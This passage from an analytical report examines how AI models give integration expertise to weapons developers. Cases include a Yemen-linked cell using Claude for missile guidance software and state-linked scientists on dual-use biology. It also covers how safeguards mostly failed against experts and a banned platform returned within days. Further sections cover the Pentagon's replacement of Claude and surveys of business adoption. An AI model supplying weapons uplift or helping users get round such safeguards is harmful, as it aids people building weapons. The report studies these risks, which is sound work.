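Shah connects the cell with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area, whereas Anthropic gives only a location. If Shah is right, the cell could have drawn on an organisation experienced at firing missiles. CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, described some earlier Houthi missile strikes on ships, at ranges of 300 to 600 km, as "significant feats of marksmanship". But the Houthis may not have designed the missiles they fired. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments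 seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iran has continued to supply the Houthis.

A group with that background might know how to assemble and launch a missile but have no one who could write guidance software. This would fit both Shah's argument and Anthropic's remark about existing expertise, which covers hardware and firmware but does not establish how much the cell knew about guidance. Claude would then have filled one gap in a team that already had most of the other skills. AI similarly helped trained biologists work in a neighbouring field in the plant disease exercise Anthropic ran the same month.

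Whether a model supplies labour or know-how also depends on who is using it. A Chinese institute that uses a model instead of hiring another programmer saves a salary. An isolated armed group may be unable to hire a programmer at any salary, in which case the same help gives it expertise it lacked.

Members of the cell still had to divide the project into jobs, decide what to accept from Claude and connect the result to a real rocket themselves. Guru and colleagues found that the ability to organise a model's work distinguishes the most dangerous hackers, and it may have mattered here too. Claude also could not supply parts, and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that Houthi weapons assembly needs imported components at every level.

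### What one failed test can tell

The failed launch is weak evidence that AI cannot replace engineers, because competent teams also fail, as Livermore did with its first two nuclear tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent team's first test fails half the time and an incompetent team's fails nine times in ten. A single failure would then multiply the odds that a team is incompetent by only 1.8.

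The cause of the failure is also unknown. It could have been the software, the rocket, the way the two fitted together or the launch itself. Only a software fault would count directly against Claude's work, and even that might have come from a wrong description of the rocket, which a model cannot check. Anthropic does not report whether Claude's explanation of the failure was right or whether the cell acted on it.

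The launch shows that the project had got beyond writing code and that the cell had something to fire. A test gives a team information that it cannot get from documents or simulations. The Soviet and British bomb teams and the staff of the Stepnogorsk factory learned in the same way. A group that fails and can try again may be closer to a working weapon than one that has never tested anything.

Whether the cell can try again is uncertain. Anthropic banned the accounts connected with it, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that work offline and do not need Claude. Losing access to the model may slow the cell down, but it still has the part of the model's help that was codified in those tools.

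### Models are getting better at this work

None of the weapons cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Reuters that models a year earlier would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). This kind of help was therefore improving quickly when the cases occurred.

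On the same day as the misuse report, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The paper found consistent progress on simulated weapons engineering. Stronger models completed tasks that weaker ones failed, though no model could do some of the hardest. The open-weight models tested were behind the best closed ones, but close enough that the team warned against relying on the gap for safety. If that gap closes, a weapons developer will be able to get similar help from a model that no company can switch off.

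The tests took place entirely in simulation and did not measure uplift, which is how much a group would gain over working without AI. The Red Team accepts that nothing substitutes for testing on real hardware and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment still limits what groups can build. It also argues that the results are a minimum, because the models worked without internet access or a person to catch their mistakes. That seems right for writing software, but less clearly so for building a whole weapon, where the human partner has to solve problems that the simulation leaves out.

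The Red Team says that real groups are already "successfully using models for this kind of work". These groups have used models to write software, but the misuse report does not describe any weapon that worked in the field.

### Trained scientists want these models too

The misuse report also describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons. Most had state funding or worked at state-linked institutions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and says it does not assert that they intended harm.

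Claude helped much more in some cases than in others. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the benefit limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic then examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

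These cases are evidence of demand for American models. Scientists who already have training, colleagues and laboratories go to some trouble to use models that are not available in their countries, so they presumably find them useful. But scientists everywhere use AI to write grant applications, and a wish to save time is little evidence of what the research is for. The scientists themselves may not know its purpose. Anthropic notes that most researchers in the secret Soviet bioweapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

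One of these cases bears on whether a supplier can withhold this expertise. An online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models lost its Claude accounts in May 2026, but its operator was back within days. Where Anthropic's biology safeguards applied, they kept the scientist with the thousands of messages on the weaker models. But the safeguards are meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, and they mostly did not stop experts doing newer work. Anthropic concluded that it would have to check who its users are as well as what they ask.

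### One company's view

Other published evidence is thin. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), deals only with propaganda. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions concerned poisons, and asking a question is much less than running a weapons programme. The nearest government equivalent is GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), in which American auditors got usable planning information from four leading chatbots. The auditors were not weapons developers and did not carry out the plans.

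Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's account. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims cannot be verified. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its public image, since according to WDBO it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. But if it had only wanted to advertise the power of its models, it could have left out the failed test and the developers' existing expertise.

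As with the criminal cases, Anthropic picked the most notable weapons cases, so they don't show how many weapons developers use AI or how many gave up on it.

The company also sees only part of each project, and it admits that it saw little of the wider programme in Yemen. It can read the code that Claude wrote but cannot see whether a part broke in the workshop, so projects may look more advanced than they are. It also cannot see work done with other models, which can make projects look less advanced than they are. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI may turn to different models at different stages. A developer who used only a downloaded model would leave no record with any company. Investigators might eventually recover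 the weapon, and they can often trace a component to its supplier, but they may not be able to tell from the guidance software whether a person or a model wrote it.

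## What happened when suppliers of expertise withdrew

Integration expertise can be a chokepoint only if someone can withhold it effectively. Bans on individual users often fail. The biology platform that lost its Claude accounts in May 2026, for example, was back within days. An army cannot easily return under another name, so disputes between armed forces and their suppliers are a better test. A refusal works if the army cannot find a replacement in time or has to accept a much worse one. Since 2018 Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each stopped supplying something to a military customer, willingly or not. In the 1990s Western governments tried to keep expertise from hostile states by paying former Soviet weapons scientists.

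### Google leaves Maven

Google supplied Project Maven with image-recognition software and engineers to adapt it. Steckler recounts that thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 and that the company soon announced it would not renew the contract. The contract ran until March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to make other arrangements.

The Pentagon had no trouble finding other suppliers for Project Maven. The start-up Clarifai was already working on it, and Palantir later took a central role. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million of Maven work after Google left. Google's exit was also incomplete. The Intercept reported in 2019 that the company taking over the work would run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

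It is hard to say what the Pentagon lost when Google withdrew from Maven. The software was poor while Google was working on it and remained poor for years afterward. The Pentagon kept the drone footage, the analysts, the budget and its own staff, who knew what the analysts needed. Google's engineers may have been better than their successors, but no one has published a comparison.

Google's refusal did not last either. It lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025 and has since signed a new Pentagon contract.

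### Microsoft and one Israeli unit

Microsoft's dealings with Israel come closer to a sale of integration expertise. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's defence ministry had agreed to buy about 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy from Microsoft between October 2023 and June 2024, for about $10 million. That is roughly fourteen full-time workers at just over $500 an hour each.

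In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it announced it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. It said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and it did not announce an end to its engineering support for the rest of the military.

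Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings elsewhere about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian, the unit took them out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Moving stored files is much easier than replacing engineers, however, and nobody outside the unit knows how much work it took to rebuild the tools that searched the recordings.

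A customer can also guard against a supplier's withdrawal in the contract. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's cloud agreement with Google and Amazon appeared to forbid the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their services the way Microsoft had.

### Anthropic's two conditions

At the start of 2026, Anthropic looked far harder to replace than Google had been. It had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes.

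On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until that Friday to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to cut ties with the company and declare it a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to tailor its model to the military's needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that the military needs it.

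Anthropic did not give way. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

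The Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier after it refused to drop two conditions, but continued to use Claude, including in the war with Iran. Anthropic did not withdraw the model. The case is therefore a good test of how fast an army can replace a model, but a weak test of what a sudden refusal would do, because the Pentagon never had to fight without Claude before it had a replacement.

### What the courts decided

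The government had used two laws against Anthropic, which led to cases in two courts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

The federal court in northern California took the opposite view in August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The judge found that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The ruling barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut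 Anthropic off from the federal government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes those measures as unconstitutional punishment for protected speech.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that it probably would, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled since, so the designation stands for now.

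According to Morse, the court's majority held that the defence secretary could lawfully blacklist Anthropic at once on urgent national security grounds, although the dispute had begun as a disagreement over contract terms. Vincent (2026) reported on the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former US officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". If the ruling survives, a company with doubts about military work has a reason to stay out from the start, because it could lose far more than one contract by objecting later.

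### Seven months to replace Claude

In March, estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to a year and a half, partly because people were describing different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of the prompts and workflows in its Maven Smart System. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. New systems also need security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

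The Pentagon took just over seven months to stop using Claude. By 20 March the Marine Corps had told the defence publisher Janes that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

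The deadline was around the start of September, so the Pentagon missed it by about a month. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) gives a similar figure. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) instead puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Several things made the replacement easier than Saunders expected. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to weapons. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other leading AI companies had already been negotiating with the Pentagon before the break. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that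 generals were suddenly calling smaller defence firms.

I think the most important reason is that Palantir, the Pentagon's main supplier of integration expertise, stayed when the Pentagon lost a supplier of models. Palantir had connected Maven to the military's data and knew how the pieces fitted together, so it could replace Claude with another model.

### What the military lost on the way

The switch still disrupted work. In March, officials told reporters for the Air Force Times article that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Some staff delayed the change because they were still building something with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. One contractor said that IT staff hated the order because they "had finally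 gotten operators comfortable using AI".

Sources disagree about whether the replacements are worse. The same contractor called Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Six months later, Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells Maven, so neither man was likely to report a problem. But the rival models had also improved since March, so the earlier and later accounts could both have been right at the time.

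Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months had learned which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. The loss of this tacit knowledge would be hard to see from outside, and the military has to rebuild it each time it changes supplier.

An official told Vincent in September that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email. These limits were a bigger handicap than the loss of any one model, because a supplier that refuses to provide a model can do little harm to an organisation that gets only a fraction of the benefit from the models it has.

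Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model and now wanted several. Anthropic had leverage largely because it was the only company on the classified networks. Its use of that leverage gave the Pentagon a reason to prevent any supplier from having as much again.

### Can scarce staff refuse?

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined employees' power to refuse. Belfield argued that AI workers' campaigns had succeeded because the workers shared a coherent culture and because demand for their skills far exceeded supply. Companies had to listen to researchers they could not easily replace. Belfield expected some of the favourable conditions to last, such as the industry's reliance on highly skilled labour, but was unsure whether AI workers would remain scarce or committed to acting together.

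Maven gives this argument limited support. Google's employees changed what Google did but not what the Pentagon could buy, because they had bargaining power only over their employer, and the Pentagon could go to another company. The scarcity of expertise does not help much with this, because when one engineer resigns on principle, others are still free to do the work elsewhere.

Employers have since become more willing to resist employee protests. Google fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, and Microsoft fired several protesters in 2025. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 soon afterwards, but the review behind that decision followed a Guardian article, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed. In 2026 OpenAI and Google kept their Pentagon contracts despite criticism and resignations.

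Employees could still influence the terms of military use. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but it hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from employees and the public, Scientific American reports. Limits on surveillance were one of the two things Anthropic had asked for. So pressure from employees may have done more to change how the military can use AI than to stop the military from getting it. Outsiders cannot check how well the added limits work on a classified network.

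A joint refusal by employees of several companies would be a fairer test of Belfield's argument. February 2026 was a good opportunity for one, because four leading companies were discussing terms with the same customer. But when one company turns down a contract, it becomes more attractive to the others, and OpenAI took this one almost immediately.

### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

Western governments had no authority over former Soviet weapons scientists, so they could only pay them not to sell what they knew. The payments were research grants from science centres in Moscow and Kiev (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The need seemed real, since Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a former director of one bioweapons institute, desperate for work, offered his services to the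 Chinese embassy in 1992.

For years hardly anyone checked whether Western grants to Russian scientists worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, used a survey to find out (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). They sampled more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes (Ball and Gerber, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*). Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied.

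About 21% of the scientists surveyed said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among the rest. These published figures do not quite match, because each group made up half the sample and the overall share should therefore be 18.5%. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

The difference is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who win grants are probably more successful and better connected abroad, and so have less reason to consider North Korea. A better comparison would be with scientists who applied and were turned down, but Ball's figures combine them with those who never applied. The survey measured only what people said they might do. The nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out many scientists whose knowledge caused the most concern.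 The grant programme also paid for the study.

Even if the grants halved the number of willing scientists, that might not have been enough, because one experienced person can teach many others, although a whole weapons programme needs more than one. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) describes reports of Iranian recruiters visiting former bioweapons institutes, where two people said they knew about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. About 300 former bioweapons scientists had left the old Soviet states for the West and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

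Scientists could also pass on their skills without leaving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem increasingly involved foreigners coming to be trained. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Grants to keep scientists at home could do little to prevent such training. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, the grants may also have preserved the teams that a revived weapons programme would need.

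The grants did have an advantage over the corporate refusals, because they gave the people with the knowledge a reason to prefer other work. Of those surveyed, 61% said that Western funding had encouraged Russian scientists to do more civilian research. When one company refuses work, its rivals have a stronger reason to accept it.

### When a refusal would hold

A supplier's refusal has more effect when few others could do the work, regardless of how many already do it. Claude had no competitor on classified networks in February 2026, but several competitors could have done the work there. The Pentagon needed months to admit them because of its own approval rules, which a government can relax when it is in a hurry.

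When a system is deeply customised, a supplier's refusal disrupts the customer for longer. Swapping the model was quick, but much of the expected cost came from rebuilding workflows and retraining people. A company that had spent years fitting a system to a customer's data could therefore do far more damage by leaving than a company that supplied one component. If Palantir had withdrawn from Maven, the disruption might have lasted longer than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. No integrator of that importance has withdrawn, and those that depend on military customers have the least reason to. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March that technology companies that "screw the military" could cause their technology to be nationalised.

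Suppliers also have to coordinate their refusal, because a single willing supplier can undo it, as A. Q. Khan did by supplying nuclear technology to states that wanted it. Competing companies find it hard to agree to refuse, and harder to keep refusing for years. Export controls can bind all of a country's suppliers, but a government will not use them against its own military, which is the customer in the Google and Anthropic cases.

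These customers were also rich states that other companies wanted to serve. A small armed group has fewer sellers to turn to and may not be able to pay for a rebuild, so the same refusal could hold it back for longer, provided it still needs the supplier. The cell in Yemen lost its Claude accounts but kept the offline simulation tools it had already built with them.

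## Surveys and field studies of companies adopting AI

Ordinary companies use the same models as criminals and armed forces, but under much better conditions. They have legal access, hire openly, and can call the supplier when something breaks. If they still need years to benefit much from AI, the delay roughly indicates how hard integration is when nobody is trying to prevent it. Companies are also easier to study than gangs or weapons programmes because researchers can survey them.

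### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest figures, which Goldman Sachs published on 1 December. Of the businesses that replied, 25.0% had used AI and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. It was around 14% in retail in May, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

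In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI. The share was 32% when weighted by employment, because those firms employed a disproportionate number of people. The findings come from a survey that received about 117,000 replies last winter, a response rate of about 10%.

The wording of the question matters at least as much as the sample. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out marketing, accounting and other office work. When it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) warns that several early papers used the old figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly. The paper suggests that even the new question misses a lot of adoption, because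 the pattern in European data would predict a US figure of about 34%.

Surveys of people give even higher numbers than surveys of firms. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks a random sample of American employees.

| Who answered | Question | Yes | Source |
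| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses, late 2025 | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks? | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| US businesses, after the change of wording | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks? | 17% | St. Louis Fed |
| US businesses, latest figures | Same question | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US employees, August 2026 | Has your organisation integrated AI? | 49% | Gallup |
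| US employees, August 2026 | Do you use AI at work at least a few times a year? | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees, August 2026 | Do you use it daily? | 16% | Gallup |
| Managers and staff worldwide, mid-2026 | Does your organisation regularly use AI in at least one function? | nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

These figures are compatible because over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, while the Census Bureau counts each business equally, whatever its size.

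Firms have recently been adopting AI faster than they planned. The latest Census figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Adoption was closer to plans in early 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months and roughly that share was using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

A firm that does not use AI may lack the skill or have no need for it. JBizNews reports that nearly 82% of American firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable" to their business. The ECB found that euro-area companies that use AI little or not at all most often blame a lack of AI skills, followed by worries about data, privacy and ethics, and then incompatible systems. Only the European answers are evidence of a barrier, and managers may find it easier to blame a skills shortage than to admit a lack of interest.

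Most firms that use AI have not integrated it far. In the Census data, 57% of them use it in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing are the most common functions, and production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common. Workers most often use AI for writing or editing, which they can do by pasting text into a chatbot and copying out the answer, without connecting the chatbot to anything else.

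### Workers save time, but profits barely move

In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations using AI across the whole enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, and that share was also unchanged.

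Almost three-quarters of this successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. The survey doesn't show whether the redesign caused the profits, since the group has only 92 members and a company already doing well can more easily afford to reorganise. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the report's authors, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change", which is close to the definition of absorptive capacity. McKinsey is paid to help companies change, so it has an incentive to reach this diagnosis.

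Flat profits are also weaker evidence of failed integration than they look. If every company in an industry gets the same benefit from AI, competition may force them to pass most of it on to customers as lower prices.

American employees report the same gap. In May 2026, 65% of those in organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Andy Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, employees reported larger gains where the tools fit well into existing systems and managers supported their use.

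A small minority of workers gets most of the benefit from AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults last summer, found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for more than half of all the hours saved, while 55% do not use it regularly. In the evidence on criminal use, too, a few capable users gain a great deal and most people gain little. The gains may be similarly concentrated across industries. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few AI-heavy American industries whose payrolls are shrinking.

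### The claim that 95% of projects fail

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed in August that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. This is the best-known figure on the subject and one of the least reliable. NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that designs protocols for networks of AI agents. Technology shares fell the week the report was published, and Jeremy Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes how traders treated it as a judgment on AI as a whole.

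The 95% figure comes from how far companies got in adopting AI tools made for a specific task. About 60% had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. Rob Wiblin, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, points out that the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot. Of the companies that did run one, a quarter succeeded.

The standard for success was also high. A tool counted as successful only if users or executives had described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that helped modestly counted as a failure. The report calls its numbers "directionally accurate" and says they come from interviews, not company records. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticizes the report for presenting no data that readers could use to check the 95% figure. The report's authors also had something to gain,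 since according to Wiblin all of them were developing or selling the kind of agent technology it recommends as the solution, though Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results.

Two months later, a Wharton report found that 75% of large companies already had a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the two findings. Both could be accurate for the same companies, because a manager's impression that an investment is paying off is a much easier standard to meet than a marked and sustained effect.

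The MIT report's less famous findings are more relevant to integration. It attributes failures mainly to tools that do not retain feedback or fit into the way people work. It also says that projects with an outside partner succeeded twice as often as those that companies built alone. The best mid-sized companies, it says, went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large ones took nine months or more. These findings are plausible but rest on the same interviews. Kahn gives success rates of 67% for bought tools and a third of that for tools built in-house, which matches neither the twofold difference nor an overall success rate of 5%. Companies may also buy tools for standard jobs and build their own only for awkward ones, which would make buying look better than it is.

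Employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI accounts for work, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. Employees evidently found a general model useful straight away, but companies had difficulty when they tried to connect one to their own systems.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

Companies have been slow to profit from powerful technology before. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the standard account. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass 50% until the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity finally surged.

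In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that meant building a new factory, so owners with a serviceable old one had good reason to wait. David's history is also partly about scarce integration expertise, because the country had to build up, one site at a time, a body of architects and engineers who had done the job before.

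Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies benefit from a general-purpose technology only after they invest in things that accountants mostly do not record, such as new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data. Economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output. While a company is making these investments, the hours spent on them count as inputs, but what those hours produce does not count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the investments yield goods that the statistics do record, and measured productivity growth is too high.

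Suppose a company of 100 people makes 100 units a week. It takes ten people off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, so output falls to 90 and statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity. The next year everyone is back and output is 115. The statisticians record a 28% rise, although output is only 15% higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the climb look like a J. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, because of unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, the true level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

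The theory could explain why so many companies report more AI activity but unchanged profits. It is hard to refute while the dip lasts, because a technology that will never raise profits looks the same at that stage. Somewhat better evidence comes from Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who tracked American factories using Census data for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, and productivity fell most at older businesses. Earlier adopters later grew faster, at least among those that survived. The AI systems ran production lines and were not general models, so the size of the dip may be different now.

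If what happened with factory electrification also happens with AI, newcomers have an advantage, as the German navy did in Horowitz's account of the battleship race. A new fraud ring has no old procedures to redesign, just as someone building a factory in 1920 had no line shafts to remove.

### Can organisations change faster this time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on David's history. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and slower changes in the habits of people and institutions. Better models directly speed up progress in methods. Changes in habits have their own limits, above all where mistakes are dangerous and organisations cannot learn by trial and error.

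One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool had done well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from flagging cases the staff had already spotted, which its accuracy score alone could not have revealed.

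The digital-economy researcher Mark Muro takes a similar view in WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*. He sees "speed limits on adoption" because the real gains come from changing how organisations work. He adds that AI is still spreading fast by historical standards. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls the speed of adoption unprecedented compared with that of electricity, personal computers and the internet. That comparison covers buying and using AI, not changing how organisations work, and electricity also spread quickly as a source of light long before manufacturers redesigned their factories around it.

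The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may be able to do much of its own integration, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would find it laborious to rebuild their work around mediocre models, but that an AI agent that could join a company like a remote employee would be far easier to fit in. Companies could then skip most of the reorganisation. There are early signs of this in McKinsey's survey, where 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build an equivalent with AI coding tools. McKinsey did not ask them whether the in-house version worked as well.

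But human employees take months to become useful too, because they have to learn how their organization works. An AI agent would avoid that delay only if it could pick up the same unwritten knowledge quickly or work without it.

### Experts slowed down and beginners sped up

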